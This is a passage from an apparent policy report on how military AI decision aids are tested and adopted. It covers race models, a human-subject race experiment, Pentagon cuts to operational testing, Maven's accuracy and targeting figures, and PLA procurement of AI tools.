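The laggard's behavior then depends on how far behind it is and how hostile the rivalry is. If the rivalry is only moderate, or the laggard isn't very capable, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If the two states are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly close behind, it risks cutting corners to gain an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it then has a fair chance of winning with a version it understands.

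This is the opposite of the two-team example, where the race was most dangerous when the teams were level. But in each model, a state far behind has little to gain by rushing. On this view, the states to worry about are those close behind a hated rival, and a country that trails by a decade is likely to hurry less.

Stafford and his co-authors also find that the safety gained by improving a technology can be partly or even wholly lost, because states become willing to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. Better test methods could have the same effect if a ministry is reassured merely because they exist.

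Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment, and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. In one of their equilibria, the follower always races, while the leader moves ahead by a chosen distance and then pauses until either safety research or the follower catches up. In the model, the follower's haste does no harm because the risk of disaster depends only on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. That assumption clearly fails for decision-support software, because a mediocre, untested target-recognition tool endangers the brigade using it even if another army has a better one.

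### What 338 people did in an online race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had taken more steps won a prize worth £2.

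Each Unsafe choice raised a player's risk of losing everything earned in the game, but the risk applied only to winners. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. One who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two hypotheses: that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64 per cent. (One figure caption reverses this last difference, but the table of averages and the regressions agree on it.)

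The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis: the researchers looked for patterns after seeing that their hypotheses had failed. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In one that controls for each player's first-round choice, the coefficient on being ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048), so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose it. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant (p = 0.113).

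Even the significant figure applies only to rounds after both players chose Safe. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the sign reverses, and players with a bigger lead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. Two simpler specifications, which don't separate these histories, have coefficients of +0.106 and +0.065, neither significant at the 5 per cent level. The title therefore considerably overstates what the data show.

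The game's rules may also explain part of the pattern. Only winners could forfeit their earnings, so a player who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe. An army that fields bad software faces the consequences even if it is behind.

The opponent's last move predicts much more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were between 1.8 and 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, and this association was significant in every specification that included the opponent's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that this is still a correlation, because everything earlier in the game influences both players. But it suggests that people match their rival's unsafe choices more reliably than they respond to their own position.

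If governments behave like these players, a catching-up state would relax its testing when it saw the leader do so, whatever the size of the gap. Members of the public playing for a few pounds are weak evidence of how governments behave, though. The players also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a defence ministry would mostly react to announcements and rumours.

### Is there a prize for coming first?

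Most of these models assume that coming first is worth a great deal. That may be true of an AI system powerful enough to settle a rivalry for good, but it is much less true of software that matches batteries to targets, because an army that fields such software a year after its rival can still use it.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier work that separates short races, where the final prize matters most, from long ones, where competitors care more about what they earn along the way. If ignoring safety makes a competitor 50 per cent faster, everyone in a short race would be better off playing safe once the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent, but competitors tend to drift towards unsafe play until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. In a long race, competitors can instead play safe when the risk is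 low enough that everyone would be better off moving faster. Decision-support software looks more like the long race, because its benefits come gradually over many years.

The race models also differ from military reality in who gets hurt. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster harms every competitor equally. A bad decision aid hurts its owner first. If the software mistakes a tractor for a howitzer, the artillery battery wastes shells and reveals its position, or in the worst case hits its own side's troops, which helps the enemy. So with most decision aids, the laggard benefits when the leader is careless, whereas in the race models the leader's carelessness threatens the laggard too.

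A military bears the losses from its own system's mistakes, so it has a stronger reason to test than a competitor that shares its losses with everyone else. The exception is harm to civilians, which either army may undercount because the risk falls on local residents.

Forecasting tools fit the race models better. If software wrongly warns of an attack and a government strikes first, both countries suffer. Both may also be running such tools, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it chooses less safety. In the version where neither side knows its own capability, with enmity at 0.6 and both sides contributing equally to the risk, each chooses 30 per cent less safety than if only the winner's choice counted.

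### When does it pay to field untested software?

A simpler calculation fits most decision aids better than a race does. This illustration uses invented numbers and does not come from the studies above.

A ministry has a new tool that contains a serious defect with probability q. It expects one crisis at some point in the next H months, equally likely in any of them. In the crisis, a sound tool gains the country B and a defective one loses it L, compared with having no tool at all. Testing takes T months and cures every defect. If the ministry skips the testing, any defect stays. Its expected results are then:

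- **Field at once:** (1 − q)B − qL
- **Test first:** (1 − T/H)B, because the tool is useless if the crisis comes during testing

Fielding at once is better when

T/H > q(1 + L/B)

Suppose testing takes 12 months and the chance of a defect is 20 per cent. If a defective tool does as much harm as a sound one does good (L = B), the right-hand side is 0.4, and fielding at once is better if the horizon is shorter than 30 months. If a defective tool does three times as much harm (L = 3B), the horizon has to be shorter than 15 months. At four times the harm or more, fielding the tool untested is never the better choice.

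Being behind could raise or lower each term. This table shows how many months the 30-month threshold moves if one term alone doubles or halves (or, for longer testing, rises by half).

| Term | Why a laggard might field at once | Why a laggard might test first |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, H | It expects an attack soon | It expects a long peacetime rivalry |
| Gain, B | Its present staff work is poor, so sound software helps more (40 months) | It lacks the data links and trained officers to use the tool well (20 months) |
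| Loss, L | It is already losing, so another failure costs little (40 months) | It has few reserves to absorb a mistake (20 months) |
| Chance of a defect, q | It copies a proven tool closely (60 months) | It retrains the model on scarce data (15 months) |
| Testing time, T | It has few test ranges and evaluators (45 months) | It adopts procedures that others have published (15 months) |

A catching-up state can have more reason to test than the leader, even when its testing takes longer. Suppose its testing takes 18 months instead of the leader's 12, but its software is twice as likely to be defective. It should field the software immediately only if its horizon is under 22.5 months, compared with 30 months for the leader.

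The clearest reason for a state to skip testing is that war seems close, and this applies whether the state is ahead or behind. Based on these numbers, a country that is behind but safe has little excuse for skipping tests.

A ministry can't know q, the chance of a defect, without testing, so it may get the sum wrong. If it has seen only the tools that the leader kept, it may guess that q is 10 per cent when it is really 40. It will then believe that fielding at once makes sense at any horizon under 60 months, when the true threshold is 15. A mistake of that size matters more than most of the changes in the table, and laggards seem more prone to it because they rely more on what they can see of others.

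The calculation also uses an optimistic figure for how many defects tests catch. If a state's testers catch only half, the threshold in the basic case rises from 30 months to 48, because the ministry waits a year for a smaller benefit.

The most important assumption is that fielding ends the testing. Suppose instead that the ministry gives the tool to its units and carries on testing, which is known as concurrency, and that it cures any defect after the same T months. From then on, the two options give the same result. The only difference is in the first T months, when the choice is between an untested tool and none at all, so fielding at once is better whenever

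(1 − q)B > qL

Neither the horizon nor the testing time appears in this condition. With a 20 per cent chance of a defect and L = 3B, a state that would abandon testing after fielding should field at once only if its horizon is shorter than 15 months, but a state that would continue testing should field at once even if it expects no crisis for ten years. So the size of the gap with the leader may matter less than whether the testers keep their jobs and their access to the system after units receive it. Pressures inside a ministry often make that less likely. The condition also covers only average outcomes, and a particular brigade could still have a defective version in month three.

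### Letting the leader go first

Unlike the leader, a state that is behind can wait, see how the leader's system performs, and copy what works. Economists call this a second-mover advantage, and it is a serious objection to the idea that being behind makes states reckless.

Adding a third option to the calculation shows how much watching the leader could be worth. The ministry fields nothing for six months while it watches the leader use the tool, then fields a close copy without testing it. If watching halves the chance of a defect, from 20 per cent to 10, and L = 3B, fielding at once is now best only for horizons under 9 months. Testing first is best for horizons over 21 months, and watching and copying is best in between.

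Being able to watch the first mover therefore makes a state slower to field software, but also less likely to test it. In that middle range, the second mover would look reckless to an observer who counted only its trials, because it runs none, yet the tool it fields is half as likely to be defective as one it had fielded at once.

A laggard can learn from the leader's failures only if it can see them, keeps its copy close to the original and, most of all, has time. *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that laggards are more likely to wait when the rivalry is moderate or the gap is wide. A government that expects an invasion within months will not wait to study another state's software.

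A ministry that has the time can test its own version while it watches the leader's. The six months of watching then add no delay, and its testers can turn each of the leader's public failures into a new test case. How much they learn depends on how carefully the leader tests and how much of the results it lets others see.

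## What standard of testing does the leader set?

Most of what outsiders know about American testing of AI decision support concerns one system, Maven. Project Maven began in 2017, when intelligence analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching drone video. Cameron Stanley, now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee that the project's engineers wanted software that would alert analysts to the moments worth watching.

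The first algorithm reached the Middle East that December, after six months of development, and labelled footage from ScanEagle drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The Pentagon was therefore fielding and testing Maven at the same time from the project's first year.

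Stanley said good image recognition did little for an analyst who still had to work across eight disconnected screens, so Maven's engineers joined military units and studied how they worked. From late 2020, the XVIII Airborne Corps tried the resulting software in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps held at least ten rounds, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The Maven Smart System came out of these exercises, and CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes it as the joint work of the corps and a group of technology companies.

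Scarlet Dragon was very good testing in one respect, because the soldiers who would use the software tried it repeatedly and the developers could fix what didn't work. But the corps was helping to build the system it was judging, and each improvement made the results of earlier rounds less relevant.

### Who does the testing?

Maven's developers are the first to test it. Palantir, a data company, became the main contractor after Google withdrew in 2018 over employee protests. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the image-recognition models from 2022. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads, paid for the licences and managed the functions that work with text.

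In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO in charge of the whole Maven Smart System and made Maven a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget. The CDAO now runs Maven, promotes it across the department and measures its success. It may test Maven conscientiously, but it has an interest in finding that the system works.

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is supposed to provide the independent check. Congress created it in 1983, and the Senate confirms its head, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. It oversees the operational testing of major acquisition programmes (those above certain cost thresholds) and of any others that its director or the defence secretary adds. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, stresses that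 this testing has to show whether a weapon is useful in combat, so the office's role is validation.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no entry for Maven among the department-wide or Army programmes, although it has entries for other command-and-control software. The most likely reason is administrative, since Maven was developed outside the formal acquisition system and became a programme of record only in the month the report came out. Others may have tested it thoroughly in secret, but the public has no independent operational assessment of Maven like the ones it gets for the F-35 fighter or the Army's trucks.

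### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. This cut the office by about half, from the 94 staff reported in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and put its senior leaders on leave. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year, and described the functions he was cutting as redundant or not required by law.

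The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). A Senate committee had requested the review in its report on the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The number of authorised civilian posts fell by two-thirds and then partly recovered:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
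|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Over the same period, DOT&E cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. That still leaves nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from three before the cuts.

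Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. The break in contractor support also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Staff also worried that the armed services could avoid some operational testing by using the "middle tier", a faster acquisition route. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their views, but the staffing figures support what they said about workload.

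DOT&E's own annual report is much more positive. Carroll Quade, the Navy testing official whom Hegseth appointed to run the office, wants to shorten the cycle by merging contractor, developmental and operational testing. He also wants rigorous statistics, validated simulations and proper surveys of operators' workload and frustration. Merging the tests would expose faults earlier, when they are cheap to fix, but it would also make evaluators more dependent on data from the company selling the product.

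### Thirty days to field a new model

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy in January, as a memorandum from Hegseth to his commanders and senior officials. Several of his orders affect testing:

- **Model updates:** the CDAO must arrange for the latest commercial models to be ready for military use within 30 days of their public release.
- **Waivers:** a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth included test and evaluation in his list of "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring.
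- **Measures of success:** the CDAO tracks how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and what effect they have on missions. Use and effect are to be the main basis for future funding.

The 30 days have to cover security checks and integration as well as testing, which leaves less time for the 299 failure-free trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. A computer can run that many image-recognition tests overnight if somebody has labelled the images, but a working headquarters staff cannot get through that many realistic planning problems.

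The board can't waive an act of Congress, so DOT&E must still oversee major programmes. GAO asks whether Congress needs explicit requirements for other programmes, which suggests that their protection is weaker. The board also answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, who has overseen the CDAO since August 2025. That official is therefore responsible both for getting AI into use quickly and for the board that can waive its tests.

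Rewarding usage is risky. If officers suffer from automation bias, they will use a fluent but mistaken planning tool as much as a good one, and the usage figures will look excellent. Mission impact is a better measure, provided someone works out what would have happened without the tool.

President Trump added a second layer on 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a move from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That is fair, but the memorandum also makes "assurance" one of its four pillars and requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gives the secretary of war, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for review.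 The government may never publish all of these methods. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

A less noticed clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its stated aim is to stop vendors from switching systems off or degrading them, but it could also help testers a great deal, because it would stop a vendor from quietly replacing the model they had approved.

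Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, object that the memorandum directs no funding to assurance and names no office responsible for it. They are right about the funding but only partly right about the office, because the memorandum says who must produce the methods, though not who must apply them to each system. They also mistakenly attribute the one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum instead of the January strategy.

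The Agent Network programme, which Hegseth wants to cover everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike, will test these arrangements severely. Indo-Pacific Command, which would run a war with China, is helping to lead it. Agent Network was one of seven "pace-setting projects" that were supposed to give users a first demonstration within six months. Kane and Chaudhry write that the department missed this July deadline and has not said where the projects stand. The department had announced Agent Network's launch in June but gave no test results. Richard and colleagues' review of test methods suggests that convincing results would be hard to get.

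### Sixty per cent against 84

Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported the best-known accuracy figures for Maven in February 2024. According to a summary, *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven's training data came disproportionately from deserts, and the system did worse elsewhere.

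These figures don't show that Maven had deteriorated since 2017, when the early algorithm scored 80 per cent, because the tests differed in imagery and probably in what they counted. The summary also doesn't give the number of trials or separate missed objects from false alarms.

The figures also don't measure how well analysts perform with Maven's help, which depends on how the two work together. Suppose the figures are the shares of real targets that Maven and an analyst would each find alone, and that their misses are independent. If both search all the images, together they find about 94 per cent of the targets. If the analyst looks only at what Maven flags, they find about 50 per cent, which is worse than the analyst alone. The same software could therefore help one headquarters and harm another that uses it differently.

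Nobody seems to have published newer accuracy figures, though they would settle much of the question. CSIS reports that "by all accounts" Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, but doesn't say how much more accurate it is. Stanley told Congress that advanced AI is often more accurate than any analyst working alone, also without giving a number. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, describe the Pentagon's command-and-control tools as "validated" and accurate enough to save lives. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Radha Plumb used to run the CDAO, so they may well have seen evidence that their readers haven't. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the government won't tell the public whether these systems work at all.

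Maven has probably improved, since image recognition generally has and the military has had two more years of data. How much it has improved, and in what terrain, is unknown.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, produced much bigger numbers, nearly all of them about speed.

| Claim | Who gives it | What it measures |
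|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | CSIS; Kane and Chaudhry, citing the *Washington Post* | Targets struck with Maven's help (CSIS), or targets it generated and ranked (Kane and Chaudhry) |
| More than 13,000 targets | Stanley | Targets struck with the help of Maven and a related data platform |
| 5,000 targets a day | An official of the geospatial agency, in Manson's book on Maven | Targets the system can process once it includes a language model |

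*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) dates the 13,000 to the first 38 days of the war. That averages about 340 a day, a third of the first day's pace and far below the 5,000 that Maven can supposedly process.

The comparisons with earlier wars are shaky. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies a previous limit of about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry write that the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests that the older methods managed several hundred. Perhaps the first figure is what a single targeting team could process and the second is everything the force struck. Stanley told Congress that targeting now took seconds rather than days and, a page later, that synchronising it took hours rather than weeks.

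A higher pace leaves less time for checking. If a cell of 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time at 1,000 targets a day, and just under three at 5,000. Central Command surely had more than 20 people on the job, but the time per target shrinks in the same proportion unless staff numbers grow. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI has shaped.

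None of these figures includes the number of wrong targets, which became an urgent question after the deadly strike on a school in Minab. Steckler adds that it has been hard to get good strategic results from the bombardment, and compares the target count with the tallies of sorties over Vietnam. The campaign shows that the American military trusts Maven enough to use it on a very large scale, but this is only indirect evidence about the software.

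### The case for speed, and the reply

Hegseth argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future. He wrote in the January strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he described test and evaluation, along with other barriers, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences." Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Barrier Removal Board, likewise says that "speed defines victory in the AI era" in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

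Stanley's argument is more practical. He told Congress that before Maven, the department kept soldiers away from development and too often delivered systems that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem. Carefully testing software is of little use if nobody needs it, and giving users an early version is often the quickest way to find out what they need. Stanley thinks the war with Iran has now settled the matter, and that the remaining question is "not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million people.

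Plumb and Horowitz also want faster adoption, but they say the Pentagon can move quickly and still use AI responsibly. They regard human oversight and clear accountability as protections the Pentagon already has, and they worry more about promising tools that never get past the pilot stage.

The critics concede much of this. Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. In a separate review, GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising the Pentagon's testing policy, such as involving testers in acquisition strategies and testing in repeated rounds with continuing input from users. The department fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. So hardly anyone defends the old process, which left a lengthy test until the end of a long development.

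The disagreement is over whether the Pentagon can still evaluate the systems it fields. Kane and Chaudhry point out that on 1 May it raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. They also cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. That range is less worrying now because newer models have replaced those tested, and Maven's users can give the model documents to work from. But it still shows that a model's reliability on one task is a poor guide to its reliability on another.

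They warn both that officers will defer too much to a fluent model and that officers will stop using a model if nobody has worked out where it fails. These warnings are in tension, but both could come true, in different units or in the same unit before and after a bad mistake. The remedy in either case is to measure how officers behave with the software, which is the kind of work Quade says he wants to protect.

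### Why the leader is still slow

Relaxing the tests has not made the American military quick to adopt AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, sorts the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. His case study is autonomous drones. He expects software alone to be easier to adopt, though with similar obstacles.

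Poor data is one obstacle to testing. In 2024 the manager of an Army project to deliver trusted AI said the service's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Without labelled data, the Army can neither train a model properly nor test it.

Culture may do more harm to testing than to the speed of adoption. Steckler's squadron spent years pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, although it soon became clear that this did not make them more effective in combat. Units began leaving the drones behind when they deployed. The Army nevertheless named the squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea, and was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing the programme's end. An organisation that rewards officers for reporting success will also get favourable reports on its AI.

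Some of the reforms also remove things that testers need. The Pentagon has abolished its notoriously slow process for setting requirements, which Steckler credits with at least making clear what the military wanted. Without a written specification, testers have nothing to verify a system against. Steckler recommends that testing and oversight be "modernized, not eliminated", with more money for test environments and for teams that try to break the software.

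### What a follower could conclude

Foreign analysts can read most of these documents. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, appeared less than three weeks after Trump signed his memorandum.

By the time Hegseth issued his strategy, the Pentagon had used versions of Maven for eight years and put the software through at least ten rounds of exercises with the soldiers who would rely on it. It also still had a test office with a legal mandate, though the office was short of staff. A ministry in a hurry could easily conclude from the strategy that the leader has decided testing is an obstacle. Some ministries, like the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, may follow suit without first doing similar testing or gaining similar experience.

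The record contains little evidence of how well the software performs. The latest public accuracy figure is from 2024 and is worse than the human one. Software trained largely on deserts was probably better suited to the campaign in Iran, much of which is arid, than it would be to a war in forests or at sea. A state that expects to fight in those conditions can't estimate its own error rate from the 13,000 targets in the American campaign and will have to measure it.

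## How is China's military adopting and testing these systems?

Public documents show in some detail which AI tools China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has asked companies to build, but they reveal much less about which of them work or have reached its units. The PLA has no records from a recent major war to consult, because it last fought one in 1979, against Vietnam. The American campaign in Iran is also a poor guide to a war over Taiwan, where China would have to fight at sea, in the air and on defended beaches.

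### Why the PLA wants decision aids

Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases. In mechanisation the PLA acquires modern machinery, in "informatization" it connects its forces through information networks, and in "intelligentization" it adds AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), an earlier CSET study, notes that in a 2017 speech Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the commission that runs the armed forces, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a racing driver does on a bend. The PLA has not published guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick thinks the official definitions are deliberately vague.

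The PLA also wants to make decisions faster. Like the American military, it measures itself by US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). Competition with the United States explains much of this interest, but Kania (2021) expects the PLA's own priorities and strategic culture to affect what it builds.

According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), one of those priorities is to use decision aids to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the PLA's officer corps. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) describes AI as China's substitute for direct combat experience. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that AI-enabled command could also be a way to bypass officers who might prove disloyal.

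When staff work is weak, it takes few trials to show that a tool improves on it. But officers with poor judgement are also less likely to notice a bad recommendation, and the PLA needs people with good judgement to grade the tool's answers.

Without recent combat, the PLA has to do much of its testing in simulators. Defense One (2025) reports that the PLA launched the second generation of a wargaming system called War Skull in 2020, but that it is uncertain how well the system applies to real combat. If the developers of a simulator and of a decision aid share a mistaken belief about how American commanders react to jamming, the aid could pass its simulated tests but fail in a war.

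The PLA's simulators are getting better, at least according to its own newspaper, *PLA Daily*. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026) describes a Rocket Force brigade whose soldiers often felt that their simulated exercises were like playing a computer game. Instructors also scored crews partly by impression. The brigade used AI to upgrade the system, which now includes a computer-controlled enemy and records which crews react slowly. Such records would be a useful baseline for testing a decision aid, because testers could compare crews with and without the aid. However, the article is about training and gives no figures for the improvement it reports.

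### More than 9,000 requests

Probasco and colleagues provide the most detailed public evidence of what the PLA wants. They collected more than 9,000 unclassified PLA requests for proposal from January 2023 to December 2024, each inviting companies to bid for AI-related work. To find them, they searched a larger set of procurement documents for keywords and used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to identify which ones concerned AI. They also used the model to translate the requests and extract the main details. The researchers then read a large subset, consulting the Chinese originals, to find those relevant to command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

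They counted a request as AI-related if it might involve AI software, hardware that could run it, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. The 9,000 therefore include many things that aren't decision aids, such as virtual-reality equipment. The study gives no separate total for decision aids, because many requests were too vague or too broad to classify. Those it describes cover all the main uses of such software:

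- **Forecasting:** the PLA wanted software that would read news, social media and business data and predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters.
- **Planning:** at least one request was for a tool to help operational-level commanders plan a response to major international and domestic events.
- **Coordination:** one system would match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Another would control more than 80 airborne assets at once, at distances of over 200 miles.
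- **Targeting:** many requests concerned software to find, identify and track ships, submarines, satellites or objects on land. Only a few were for software to assess the damage after a strike.

Damage assessment matters for testing because it can show whether the software identified the target correctly. A military that automates the search for targets but not damage assessment will make mistakes faster than it discovers them. The study doesn't count requests by task, though, so this imbalance is only an impression.

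Many of the requests were for technology to find submarines, which would help the PLA counter an American strength. Submarine detection is also especially hard to test. An army can photograph its own howitzers from every angle, but recordings of foreign submarines trying to stay silent are scarce, and testers may struggle to confirm whether a faint sound came from a submarine.

Some requests set numerical standards. In one, the PLA wanted cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. Verifying that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million error-free trials, which a computer could run given enough images. In another, the PLA asked for four models for detecting faked images and videos, along with three benchmark datasets that would provide some of the means to test them. Probasco and colleagues quote no accuracy requirement for a decision aid that recommends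 plans. The PLA may have set some, but it is much harder to write a standard for a good plan.

Probasco and colleagues say they don't know whether the proposals led to workable products, whether the PLA adopted any, or how well the systems performed in testing or operation. Their data also leave out classified requests, and the PLA published the open ones partly to attract companies that had never worked with it. The PLA's most important command systems may well come from established defence contractors through secret contracts, with longer deadlines and different tests. Other researchers would find the study hard to check because the requests are no longer online and it omits references to individual documents for sensitivity reasons.

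### What can a contractor test in six months?

Most of the requests had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is trying out prototypes, expects many to fail, and wants to find out quickly which are worth pursuing. The small budgets support this reading, because a military that had already decided to equip every brigade with a system would be placing larger orders.

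The deadlines also don't show that China is hastier than the United States, which fielded Maven's first algorithm after six months and now allows 30 days for new commercial models.

A contractor that spent half of a six-month contract on testing and ran ten realistic trials a day would complete about 900 trials. Spread over 72 combinations of conditions, that is about 12 trials each. Even if the system passed all 12, its failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 22 per cent. This is enough testing to decide whether a prototype deserves more money, but far too little for a system that a brigade will rely on in war.

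Trying many cheap prototypes can also mislead the buyer. Suppose the PLA orders ten competing tools, each of which is right 80 per cent of the time, and tests each on 50 cases. On average, the best scorer will get about 88 per cent by luck alone. If the PLA buys that tool because of its score, it will overestimate the tool's accuracy. It can correct this simply by testing the winner again on new cases, but a rushed programme could easily skip this step.

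Many requests also require bidders to have been in business for at least three years. This rule excludes start-ups and suggests some caution about suppliers, but it does not replace testing, because an established company can still deliver bad software.

### From target recognition to DeepSeek

CSET's 2020 data on PLA purchases showed little buying for command and control. Bresnick's summary of CSET's previous findings lists purchases for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics and maintenance, and navigation and target recognition. By 2023 and 2024, the PLA was openly asking for tools to plan operations and coordinate different forces. Its interest seems to have spread from software that recognises things to software that recommends actions.

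Horowitz's theory would predict that order, since planning software requires an organisation to change more. But the comparison is rough, because one dataset records purchases and the other records requests, many of which may never have led to a purchase. Researchers can also now use a language model to find requests that a keyword search would have missed.

Some of the later requests were to deploy DeepSeek's large language models. Probasco and colleagues take this as evidence that the three-year rule has exceptions, because DeepSeek was founded only in 2023. But this may not be an exception, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so an older company could install one for the PLA without DeepSeek bidding.

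*Research on Swarm Operations Decision-Making based on Large Language Models* describes how a general-purpose model can be used to advise on military operations. Zou, Ding and colleagues come from institutions including Zhejiang University and an aircraft design institute of AVIC, China's state aircraft manufacturer. They turned a simulated situation into text, gave it to commercial models such as GPT and DeepSeek with instructions, and converted the answers into orders for a swarm. They compared the results with those of older planning algorithms and concluded that the method was feasible and effective.

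The simulation at least provided a way to score a plan. The method is inexpensive because it gives an existing model instructions instead of training a new one. But a good result with GPT shows little about how well the method would work in a headquarters that runs DeepSeek.

The Engineering University of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, has a system called Aiwu. In *Aiwu Large Model+*, Cui, Gao and colleagues supported it with a case study and a comparison of candidate models. They reported that it was good at handling several kinds of input and at understanding military language for specific tasks. Staff officers would want these abilities, but a model that interprets an order correctly can still recommend a poor way to carry it out.

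### Forty-three per cent faster than what?

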